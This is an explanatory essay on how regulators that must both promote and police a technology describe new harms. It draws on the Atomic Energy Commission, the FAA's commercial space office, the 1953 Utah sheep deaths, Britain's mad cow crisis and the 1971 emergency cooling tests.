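# How officials who promote a technology describe its emerging harms

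## What a dual mandate is and how to recognise one

In the regulation of technology, a public body has a dual mandate when it must both help an industry grow and oversee it. (In economics, the phrase usually refers instead to the US Federal Reserve's duty to pursue both high employment and stable prices.) Governments have given one body both duties for nuclear power, farming, offshore oil, aviation and rocket launches. The arrangement matters most when a new harm appears, because the officials who have to tell the public how serious it is must also help the industry grow, which a serious harm would make harder.

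One half of a dual mandate is a promotion mandate, a duty set by law, budget or political instruction to help a technology or industry grow. U.S. law, for example, directs the Secretary of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private space launches. The Secretary has a dual mandate because the Secretary also licenses those launches, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and can refuse a licence for public safety reasons.

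Dual mandates are common. In *Promotion vs. Safety in U.S. Regulatory Agencies* (2017), Therese Jones and Ken Davidian counted about two dozen US federal agencies with both duties. Their count is rough, and Davidian worked for one such body, the FAA's space office. They noted that many of these agencies had eventually dropped promotion or split in two. They also suggested that the conflict may look milder in agencies that mainly handle financial transactions than in those that protect lives.

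### Why Congress gave one agency three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a monopoly in which only the government could own fissionable material and the plants that made or used it. Weapons were its first priority. By 1953 the monopoly had begun to look like a handicap. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) attributes the urgency of developing civilian nuclear power mainly to foreign rivals. The United States would not need the electricity for at least a generation, but officials worried about Britain's progress with civilian reactors and, much more, about the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards Moscow if the Soviets won it. President Eisenhower also wanted to show the world that atomic energy had uses other than bombs.

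The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened atomic energy to private companies. Its drafters gave the hazards little thought. George Norris, counsel to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for Congress, took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934. The phrase "to protect the health and safety of the public" recurs throughout the sections on licensing and regulation, but Congress hardly discussed what the dangers were and left the AEC to set the standards. The House and Senate reports on the bill said that wider participation "need not bring with it attendant hazards".

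The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from it. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) call these functions "in many ways inseparable" but "incompatible" in the hands of a single agency. They write that the AEC put its military and promotional work first and gradually lost credibility on safety.

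Separating promotion from oversight means placing them in different bodies with different heads, budgets and reporting lines. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, raised the idea in 1956, and the AEC's general counsel, Mitchell, and its head of licensing, Price, wrote a study of it. They opposed separation mainly because of staffing. They argued that a separate safety agency would struggle to recruit, because good specialists wanted to belong to a "recognized competent technical team". It would also lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories and with the physicists, chemists and metallurgists who advised the safety staff. Mitchell and Price also thought that a single body should weigh safety against the benefits of the new energy source and answer to Congress and the President for the whole.

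Both men worked for the agency whose powers were in question, so their conclusion is no surprise. But David Toll, who studied the matter for the Joint Committee and leaned towards publishing more of the AEC's safety reports, agreed with them for the time being. Mazuzan and Walker quote his view that the arguments against a separate agency were "perhaps more persuasive than they will be at a later stage", once commercial nuclear power had arrived. That seems right, since an argument based on scarce expertise holds only while expertise is scarce. Congress nonetheless left both functions with the AEC until 1975, eighteen years after Toll's study.

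Convenience is another reason for combining functions, as the space industry shows. When Space Services launched the first privately funded US rocket in 1982, it had to deal with 18 agencies and 22 statutes for one suborbital test, according to the FAA. Congress responded in 1984 by making the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing commercial launches. Dealing with one office is easier for applicants, but an office that Congress creates to make licensing easier has a promotional purpose from the start.

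### Terms for judging what officials say

The AEC's early years also supply examples of most of the other terms that a reader needs.

*Risk framing* is the choice of words, comparisons and scope someone uses to describe a possible harm. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said that "our great hazard" was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", applying the word "hazard" to regulation instead of radiation.

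The *standard of evidence* is how strong the evidence must be before officials accept a claim of harm or safety. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside reactor experts, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". This was candid, given how little operating experience anyone had, but it gave outsiders no threshold they could check.

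The *burden of proof* determines who must supply the evidence and what happens by default while the question is open. A company that wanted to build a reactor had to give the AEC "reasonable assurance" of safety, but it could start construction before it had final technical data, so building went ahead by default while questions remained. Walker and Wellock report that AEC officials knew this was disputable but saw no other way to develop the technology quickly.

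Regulators can fail to act on a real danger (a *missed harm*), as when they license a reactor with a flaw that later injures people. They can also act on a danger that is not real (a *false alarm*), as when they shut a reactor that would have run safely for decades. A mandate to promote a technology gives officials a reason to fear false alarms more than missed harms. But it also gives them some reason to fear missed harms, because an accident could destroy the industry, as the AEC's officials knew well.

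*Capture* occurs when a regulator, whatever its mandate, bends to the interests of the industry it oversees. For example, an inspector might pass a faulty oil rig because he hopes to get a job with its owner, even if his agency's only legal duty is safety.

### Where to look for a promotion duty

An agency's duty to promote a technology may appear in its statute, budget, performance targets or reporting line, and its leaders' careers and outside interests may add to it. The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation is a good worked example because its mandate is still in force and most of the documents are public.

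The verbs in a statute show which duties are binding. The Secretary "shall" promote launches. In the next subsection of the U.S. Code, on vehicles that carry people, the Secretary "shall" promote continuous improvement in safety but only "may" issue regulations. A statute can also prohibit regulation. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from proposing rules for the safety of people on board, except after a serious injury or a high-risk event. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) traces the repeated extensions of this "learning period", which now runs to January 2028. The notes beneath a statute can also qualify the mandate. One note still printed in the U.S. Code records a finding Congress made in 2000 that the space office should "continue to limit its promotional activities to those which support its regulatory mission". The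 finding does not repeal the duty to promote, but a cautious official can cite it.

One way to recognise a dual mandate is to check in the budget who pays for the office and what the money is for. Congress gave the space office about $42 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). In June 2025 senators were considering a fee on each launch and reentry, which would spare taxpayers but tie part of the office's income to the volume of traffic. The research budget is more revealing, because for fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $4.2 million for the FAA's research programme on commercial space safety, down from $12.38 million, and proposed that the programme turn towards work that could shorten licence processing.

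Another thing to check is whether performance targets give safety as much weight as prompt decisions. The office has 180 days to decide on an application and must notify two congressional committees when it misses the deadline. A deadline alone is not promotion, since applicants to any regulator deserve an answer. The FAA also had a safety goal and met it, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Commercial Space Launches* (2006). None of the 179 launches that the FAA had licensed over 17 years had caused a death, a serious injury or significant property damage. But the FAA had sole charge of safety at only 27 of them. Other bodies, mainly the Air Force, provided on-site oversight at the rest.

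The reporting line shows who can overrule the safety staff. In 1956 Mitchell and Price outlined two ways of dividing the work inside the AEC, with a new safety division reporting either directly to the commissioners or to the general manager, who ran the agency's daily operations. They preferred the general manager for efficiency, but the commissioners postponed even that. The space office began in the Transportation Secretary's own office in 1984 and moved to the FAA in 1995. Some members of Congress and some companies now want it to report directly to the Secretary again, arguing that the change would emphasise the space industry's importance and might bring the office more resources. Either way, the office answers to a Secretary whom Congress has told to promote launches.

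Careers and outside interests are the weakest evidence and the easiest to misuse. They include an official's past and later employers, shareholdings, and other posts held at the same time. Lewis Strauss chaired the AEC while serving as Eisenhower's special adviser on atomic energy. Murray, the commissioner who warned of the race, was an electrical manufacturer whose father had made a fortune building power stations. Neither fact proves that a safety decision went wrong. In a young industry, most of the people who understand the technology will have worked in it, and the space office competes with private companies for experienced staff. A career is only a reason to look harder at particular decisions.

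### Law, instruction and capture

A regulator may favour its industry because the law requires it to, because a politician tells it to, or because the industry has won it over. The remedies differ, so it is useful to know which cause applies.

Only the legislature can remove a legal mandate. Congress charged the FAA with promoting civil aeronautics in 1958 and removed the promotional language in October 1996, five months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, as Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* Congress did not change the separate mandate for space at that time.

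A political instruction comes from a president or minister, and a successor can withdraw it. President Reagan ordered the Department of Transportation to "promote and encourage" commercial rockets in February 1984, eight months before Congress put a similar duty into law. Instructions can also add to a statute. In September 2026 the department formed a space task force (Ryan, 2026, *DOT Forms Space Task Force as Launch Forecast Reaches 10,000 a Year*). On 5 November its press release *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced a hiring drive for the space office and three proposed changes to the launch rules. One proposal would let operators account for a vehicle's breakup when they rule out a mass-casualty accident during an uncontrolled reentry. The department says the changes cut burdens "without compromising FAA safety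 standards". The proposals cite a 2025 executive order, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026).

Capture isn't written into law, so anyone alleging it has to show it from an agency's conduct, for instance from a run of decisions that favour the industry against the agency's own evidence. A mandate to promote an industry does not prove capture. The FAA has a duty to promote the spaceflight industry, yet in 2023 it told Congress that it and the industry were both ready for rules on the safety of people aboard spacecraft, and that the learning period restricting such rules should end. The spaceflight companies on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously wanted to keep the period. Congress extended it in December 2024.

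The space office still has both duties. The promotional wording remained in the U.S. Code in 2026, and the office's *Safety Management System Manual* describes its job as protecting the public and promoting the industry. Experts whom GAO consulted in 2006 disagreed about whether this was a problem. Some saw no conflict, because the office's promotional work centred on making the industry safe. Others expected trouble as space tourism grew, especially over when to regulate passenger safety. GAO suggested that Congress consider ending the promotional role if a study then due from the Department of Transportation did not settle the question. That study recommended periodic reviews in 2008, but the Congressional Research Service found that no further formal review had followed as of May 2025.

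The table lists six dual mandates that governments later ended or broke up. These cases are well documented largely because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such mandates fail.

| Body | What it promoted | What it oversaw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Commercial nuclear power | Reactor safety and radiation | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in 1975 |
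| UK Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food | Farming and the food industry | Animal health and food safety | After the "mad cow" crisis, a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety in 2000 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Farm production | Pesticides, which it registered for sale | The new Environmental Protection Agency took over pesticides in 1970 |
| US Minerals Management Service (offshore regulator) | Offshore oil and gas leasing | Drilling safety | The Interior Department broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 |
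| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Nuclear power, through its parent ministry | Reactor safety | A new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it in 2012, after the Fukushima accident |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Civil aviation | Aircraft and airline safety | Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996 |

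## Checking how the risk is described

Officials often have to describe a new harm before anyone understands it. Their descriptions are the easiest thing for outsiders to check because they are public from the start, while the evidence behind them may stay in government files for decades. Agencies with dual mandates have repeatedly relied on the same few descriptions. Any of these can be accurate, so hearing one is a reason to ask questions but proves nothing about the official.

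| Description | What the official does | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of harm | Treats a lack of findings as a finding of safety | Has anyone looked in a way that would have found the harm? |
| Another cause | Blames the damage on something other than the technology | Does the other cause fit the facts better, and has anyone tested it as strictly? |
| A worse alternative | Compares the technology with something more harmful | Does the comparison cover the harm that people are complaining about? |
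| Outside the remit | Points out that the law gives the agency no power over the harm | Who does have the power, and has the agency asked for it? |
| Alarm or lost leadership | Names public fear, regulation or foreign rivals as the real danger | Would the official say the same if the harm proved real? |
| Critics' motives | Discusses who the critics are and what they want | Would their claim still need an answer if the worst about them were true? |
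| Dropped caveats | Repeats a finding without its qualifications | How does the statement differ from the earliest written version? |

### Short examples from the nuclear debate

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for ten years until 1971, liked to compare reactors with coal plants, and said that nuclear power "comes out looking like Mr. Clean". He had a good case on air pollution, and environmentalists of the time recognised nuclear power's advantage. But by the late 1960s many of them were complaining about the warm water that power stations released. Steam-driven stations draw cooling water from a river or lake and return it hotter, usually by 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit, which can harm fish and help foul-smelling plants grow. Walker and Wellock explain that this problem was worse with reactors, because they used steam heat less efficiently than coal plants did.

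The AEC replied that it could not regulate waste heat because the Atomic Energy Act gave it authority only over radiation. The Justice Department and the federal courts agreed, so the AEC had described its authority correctly. But when members of Congress introduced bills to extend that authority to waste heat, the AEC opposed them unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. The AEC had a fair point, since heated water affects fish the same way whichever fuel heated it, but an agency responsible only for safety would have had little reason to worry about competition. Congress eventually passed a law that also covered most fossil-fuel plants. By 1971 most of the nuclear plants that utilities were building or planning on inland waterways had cooling systems anyway, because the companies had found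 lawsuits and delays more expensive than cooling towers.

In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby said that the "great hazard" was unnecessary regulation, a clear example of naming something else as the real danger. Walker and Wellock describe his opinion as common among AEC officials. He had some reason to worry, since heavy rules can kill a young industry. But he could have said the same thing whatever the size of the radiation risk, so his listeners learned nothing about that risk from his remark. The same is true of warnings about losing a race to the Soviet Union.

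An attack on the critics has the same weakness. In June 1957, when about 2,000 American scientists had signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling against nuclear tests, President Eisenhower told reporters that the campaign looked "almost like an organized affair". The petition was organised, as any petition is, but whether fallout caused cancer and genetic damage did not depend on who had collected the signatures. A critic's interests matter much less when other people can check the measurements than when a claim rests on the critic's word alone.

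### The Utah sheep deaths of 1953

Between March and June 1953 the AEC exploded eleven nuclear devices in the Nevada desert. Two of the blasts, "Nancy" and "Harry", dropped most of the fallout on land where Utah ranchers had 11,710 sheep. That spring and summer 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died. These figures come from *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982), the second of two judgments that federal judge A. Sherman Christensen wrote about the deaths.

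The carcasses were gone by the time the first team of government veterinarians arrived in June, so they examined survivors. Robert Veenstra, an army veterinarian, concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". Robert Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, found sores that looked exactly like the burns on cattle near the first atomic test in 1945. He also noticed that one owner had moved his animals out of the area in February, before the tests began, and none of them had the symptoms. This observation helps test rival explanations. A hard winter, for example, should have hurt that herd as well.

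*Downwind in Utah* (Kichas, 2015), a history based on the Utah State Archives, reports that the AEC classified the veterinarians' reports and organised a second investigation. The new investigators, who had closer ties to the agency, concentrated on malnutrition and had no contact with the first team during their work. The AEC's wish to avoid paying compensation may explain some of this. Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, recalled hearing that the AEC could "under no circumstance" allow a precedent that made it liable for radiation damage to animals or people, according to Seegmiller's *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders*. Brower gave this account years later, but it fits the AEC's decision to pay no compensation and instead put $25,000 into a study of the grazing land.

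Both teams met at Los Alamos on 27 October 1953. An AEC official wrote a short report, which found that the evidence was, on balance, against fallout as a contributing cause. Those present signed it, although Veenstra, Thompsett and Monroe Holmes of the Public Health Service still disagreed. Holmes later distanced himself from it in an internal report. Paul Pearson, a senior AEC biologist, had already written to Veenstra with new estimates of the dose to the sheep's thyroid glands and asked whether he still blamed radiation. Veenstra answered in December that he had never relied on the thyroids alone. He had also found radiation in the kidney, spleen, rib and liver of pregnant animals in poor condition.

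That November, an AEC staff report put the gamma radiation where the sheep had grazed at no more than 5 roentgens, a unit of exposure. Christensen later found that other information in the same report implied a figure between 30 and 100. The staff also gave low readings from the backs of surviving sheep without mentioning that they were taken 26 days after the exposure, when much of the radioactivity would have decayed.

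In January 1954 the AEC announced that "it is evident that radioactivity from atomic tests was not responsible". Less than three months earlier, this conclusion had been described as supported by a preponderance of evidence. The announcement began with "on the basis of information now available", but it did not mention the veterinarians who dissented. It named Utah's health department as a reviewer of the report without mentioning that the department had not endorsed it.

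The ranchers sued in 1955. Christensen (1956), in his first judgment in *Bulloch v. United States*, criticised the AEC for giving the herders no warning and for not trying to find out where the sheep were. But he ruled that radiation had not killed the sheep. The government blamed unprecedented cold at lambing and shearing time, poor feeding, poor range and several infectious diseases. The herders and their dogs and horses had been in the same places and seemed unharmed, which strongly supported the government's case. Its experts were also nearly unanimous, and two of the three veterinarians who had first suspected radiation appeared to have changed their minds. Still, Christensen said from the bench that he was "not satisfied on the exact cause", because he found it odd that so many diseases had combined without anyone diagnosing them at the time.

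Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out documents that Christensen had not seen. He heard the matter again in 1982, and this time he found that the government had committed fraud on the court.

- Bernard Trum, an army veterinarian who was helping the government's lawyers, had sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing his opinion. Thompsett signed it with minor changes.
- The ranchers had asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with the AEC's report. The government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees". Christensen called the answer both evasive and untrue, because Veenstra had not changed his mind.
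- At the AEC's Hanford site, scientists had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. One group had nine lambs, of which four were stillborn and the rest weighed about half as much as normal. Holmes had described the Utah lambs in nearly the same terms. The government told the court that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments, and mentioned the lamb study only in footnotes.

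Christensen found no grand conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. The officials had wanted to keep the tests going. He ordered a new trial and expressly left open what had killed the sheep.

The trial never took place, because a federal appeals court reversed the judge's decision in 1985, with two of its seven judges dissenting. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the ranchers could have found all of this in 1956, because their lawyer had the veterinarians' early reports, the Hanford results were in print, and the footnotes pointed to them. He added that the Hanford ewes had developed thyroid damage, which the experts considered the telling sign, and the Utah ewes had not. He held that, in any case, fraud on the court means corrupting the court itself, for example by influencing a judge, and does not include false statements or documents. The dissenters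 thought the majority should instead have asked whether the government had tried to hide the evidence, regardless of how diligent the ranchers had been. The Supreme Court let the reversal stand in 1986.

The finding of fraud therefore has no legal force, and citing it without the appeal would be misleading. The model letter and the government's answers are still good evidence of how the AEC's side produced the appearance of agreement, because Seth did not discuss the letter and nobody disputes the wording of the answers.

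They are weaker evidence about the sheep. Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, calculated in 1979 that the ewes had died from radiation in the gut. Two scientists at other laboratories later estimated much lower doses. All three accepted the same formula but disagreed about what numbers to put into it. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reported in 1990 that the sheep's thyroids had held 250 to 1,000 times the permitted human concentration of radioactive iodine, but a safety limit for people does not show how much radiation would kill a sheep. The 1979 testimony of Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health, is more telling. Having read the documents, he thought it "extremely difficult, probably impossible" to conclude that radiation had played no part. His claim is modest, but it is enough to show that the AEC was not justified in calling the opposite "evident" in 1954.

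### Mad cow disease in Britain, 1986 to 1996

British officials acknowledged the first cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to protect the public while looking after farmers and food companies. Its scientists suspected that cattle had caught the disease from feed containing the remains of sheep with scrapie, a similar disease. This theory was comforting because people had long eaten sheep with scrapie without apparent harm. But nobody could be sure that BSE came from scrapie, or that it would still behave like scrapie after passing into cattle.

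At first the ministry worried mostly about publicity. Its chief veterinary officer warned the minister of "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and of lost exports. Another official opposed making farmers report cases, partly because it "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote both officials in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, using the papers of the later public inquiry. The government's chief medical officer did not hear about the disease until March 1988.

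In February 1988 the ministry's officials recommended destroying sick cattle, which farmers were still selling for food, and compensating the owners. The minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary wrote that MacGregor wanted to know what savings would pay for the policy and thought it would make the export position "much worse, not better". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensation for all the sick animals recorded up to mid-1988 would have cost about £1.5 million, compared with £12 billion to £15 billion for slaughtering nearly the whole national herd to wipe out the disease.

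The ministry and the health department then asked a small group of scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, a zoologist, for advice. On the day of its first meeting, in June 1988, the group insisted that sick cattle must be kept out of food. In its report of February 1989, the group called the risk to people from BSE "remote", but added that if this judgment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". The group did not recommend removing the brains of apparently healthy cattle from human food, although some of those animals would have been infected. Southwood later explained that this had seemed "a no-goer", since the ministry already thought the group's proposals "pretty revolutionary". The advice was therefore less independent than it looked, because the scientists had allowed for what the ministry would accept.

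Over the next few years, officials and ministers repeated the word "remote" far more often than the warning that came with it. The Phillips Inquiry, which the government set up in 1997 under a senior judge, found that they had cited the Southwood report's provisional opinion as scientific certainty.

In 1990 scientists learned that BSE could pass to domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, and this seriously weakened the idea that BSE behaved like scrapie. In May the government's new advisory committee told policymakers that it "would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk". It also thought it inappropriate to insist on zero risk, so a minister could honestly have told people that the risk was small and that he ate beef himself. Instead, on 7 June, the agriculture minister told the House of Commons of "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".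 His evidence was only that no human cases were known. Related brain diseases can take years to appear in people, and no reliable test could identify an infected cow before it fell ill, so nobody would yet have expected to see the harm if it existed.

When ministers admitted some doubt about the disease, they said that the ban of November 1989 on using certain cattle organs in food kept out all the dangerous material, although the ministry's scientists had told them it did not. The ministry had chosen those organs because they were easy for abattoirs to remove and worth little money, and other tissues probably carried infection too. The advisory committee said this in a 1990 draft about the safety of beef. A ministry official later assured ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone.

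The reassurances ended on 20 March 1996. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in unusually young people. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

The Phillips Inquiry reported in 2000, after 30 months of work, and was less critical of the ministry than many people expected. It found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Officials had sincerely believed that the risk was remote and had feared an alarmist overreaction. The Independent reported the inquiry's view that in their "heart of hearts" they had never expected the worst to happen. The inquiry also found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers. It nevertheless concluded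 that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake and had left the public feeling betrayed. It recommended that advisers should never water down an assessment for fear of causing alarm, and that governments should remember that "uncertainty can justify action".

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone dispute the more favourable part of this verdict. They argue that the government mainly aimed to limit short-term damage to the food industry's profits and to public spending, and that policymakers "repeatedly claimed a certainty which was unavailable and which they knew to be unavailable". The papers support them on the point about certainty, because the committee had given its advice only weeks before the minister's statement. The inquiry may also be right about what officials believed, since someone can sincerely believe a risk is remote and still overstate how much anyone knows about it.

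It is harder to tell whether the ministry favoured producers. It refused to destroy sick cattle in 1988 partly out of concern for exports, which is difficult to reconcile with the inquiry's finding. But it also wanted to save public money, and a minister with no duty to farmers might have refused for that reason alone.

### When the critics overstated the harm

The AEC's dispute with John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin is a reason not to read every reassurance as a cover-up. Both men worked at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and being insiders made them more credible. In 1969 they estimated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted dose of radiation, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Gofman accused the AEC of "legalized murder".

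The AEC had good arguments for its denial, even though it was promoting reactors, had a poor record on fallout and was telling the public not to worry, all of which are reasons for suspicion in the table above. Gofman and Tamplin had worked out the effect of small doses by extrapolating from large ones, which was open to question. They had also assumed that the whole country would receive the AEC's maximum dose, which was set for a person standing at a plant's boundary all day, every day of the year. In practice nobody could receive that much, let alone the entire population. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of what they allowed in gases. Walker and Wellock record that most radiation experts sided with the AEC.

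Being right did not help the agency much. In June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases to about a hundredth of their former level, partly as an extra precaution and partly to calm the public. Radiation specialists protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits. By then the agency had lost much of its credibility over waste heat, and it was about to lose more over tests of emergency cooling systems. When Victor Bond, a radiation expert at another government-funded laboratory, debated one of the AEC's critics, a student remarked afterward, "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." The student could have learned more by comparing the plants' measured releases with the dose that Gofman and Tamplin had assumed, which required no trust in Bond and little knowledge of biology.

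## Checking what counts as evidence and who holds it

Outsiders could check Gofman and Tamplin's claim because the plants had measured what they released. With a newer harm, there may be no measurements, or only the technology's promoters may hold them. Officials then have to decide what counts as evidence, and they may apply a double standard. They accept expert judgment or a model's prediction as evidence that something is safe, but they don't accept that it is dangerous until somebody has observed the damage happening.

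Officials should require more evidence for a surprising claim than for an ordinary one, and how much they should want before acting depends partly on the downsides of acting. But the same kinds of evidence should count whether they suggest that a technology is safe or harmful. If a calculation is good enough to license a reactor, officials shouldn't dismiss a worrying calculation of the same quality as mere theory.

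Four questions help to expose a double standard:

- Who paid for the tests, and who could cut the money?
- Who may see the results, and how soon?
- What did nobody test?
- Would the officials have accepted evidence of this quality if it had pointed the other way?

### What "no evidence of harm" is worth

Suppose a product injures someone once in every 1,000 uses, and a laboratory tests it 500 times. The chance that none of the tests causes an injury is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the laboratory could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of harm.

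A clean record does rule out injury rates above a certain limit, which statisticians estimate with the "rule of three". The limit is the injury rate, *p*, at which a clean run of *n* trials would happen only 5 per cent of the time. It is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small rates is close to 3 divided by *n*. After 500 clean trials the limit is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which is six times the true rate in this example. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 trials without an injury.

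The rule also works only if the trials resemble real use and any harm shows up before they end. The minister's 1990 assurance about British beef failed because the harm showed up later.

Nuclear power had the same difficulty with small numbers. The United States had eleven nuclear plants running in the spring of 1971. If each had run for five years without a serious loss of cooling water, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk of such an accident at about 5 per cent per plant per year, which is far too high to be reassuring. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) therefore could not have shown from experience alone that reactors were safe. Both the AEC and its critics had to rely on models, experiments and judgment.

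### The emergency cooling tests of 1970 and 1971

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. Water normally carries this heat away. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the fuel could melt, so designers added emergency core cooling systems, which rapidly feed fresh water into the core. At first the AEC expected the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. Then utilities began ordering much bigger reactors, and in October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break out of the building if emergency cooling failed. Walker and Wellock explain that from then on, protecting the public depended heavily on emergency cooling, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

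The AEC planned to get that evidence by deliberately making a test reactor in Idaho lose its cooling water, but the project ran years late. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, gives several reasons, including poor management, changes of plan and stricter quality rules. He thinks money may not have been the main one, but money was certainly short. President Johnson's budget office asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors it had judged safe. The office was using the AEC's judgment as a reason not to spend more on testing that judgment. The AEC replied that it had only given permission to build these plants, and that many safety issues had to be settled before it could let them operate.

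The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) got less money than it asked for. Its commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee both wanted rapid progress on the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to safety research on breeders. Spending on ordinary reactor safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. The AEC asked manufacturers to pay for more research, but they thought their designs already had ample margins. Some experiments stopped, so the promotion of the breeder affected the evidence on ordinary reactors without anyone having to hide or falsify anything.

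In November and December 1970 a contractor in Idaho ran four tests on a small model of a reactor. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape and then injected the emergency water. High steam pressure kept about 90 per cent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break that had drained the model.

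Besides being smaller than a real reactor, the model had only one coolant loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so in a real plant more of the water might have reached the core by another path. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much water a full-size reactor would have lost. More importantly, the researchers had not expected the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC and the manufacturers used to predict how emergency cooling would perform. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that the water would flood a real core but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

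Scientists at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory also found problems when they heated the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the tubes swell or shatter, they can block the emergency water. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. At Oak Ridge they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. Industry experiments had suggested the tubes would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found that they might swell by more than 100 per cent.

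The AEC had paid for the Idaho and Oak Ridge tests, but they did not produce the results it wanted, and it was not ready to follow them up. Stephen Hanauer, the nuclear engineer who led a task force on the problem, learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the Idaho project were about to lose their jobs. The contractor had also taken the model apart to build a better one, and there was no money to put it back together.

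Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, wanted no public discussion until Hanauer's group had reported. The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, but it did not tell the committee about the tests. Two committee members heard of the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, then hurriedly wrote to the committee that safety margins "may not be as large as those predicted previously". The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

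The AEC answered the next day that the tests did not accurately simulate a real plant. This was true, but the AEC had never seen a full-size reactor lose its coolant, so it had not checked the calculations behind its confidence against a real plant either. Other experiments that had matched the predictions also reassured its staff, but by the autumn some of the staff's own experts doubted the heat-transfer experiments. Some critics also drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. In July the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had begun by opposing the military misuse of technology, declared that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail". Four tests on a 9-inch core could not show that, though they did justify saying that nobody knew how large the safety margin was.

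On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling. Walker concludes that it hurried mainly for political reasons. The Joint Committee was to open hearings on licensing three days later, the members of the AEC's licensing boards were about to meet, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. Even so, the rules capped the temperature of the fuel tubes at 2,300 degrees and required manufacturers to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost, as it had been in Idaho. Some plants would have to reduce their peak power by 2 to 8 per cent, which the industry strongly opposed.

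William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether the 2,300-degree cap would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. Members of Hanauer's own group disagreed about how far to trust the computer programs. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II reactor in New York said it did not have enough information to grant one.

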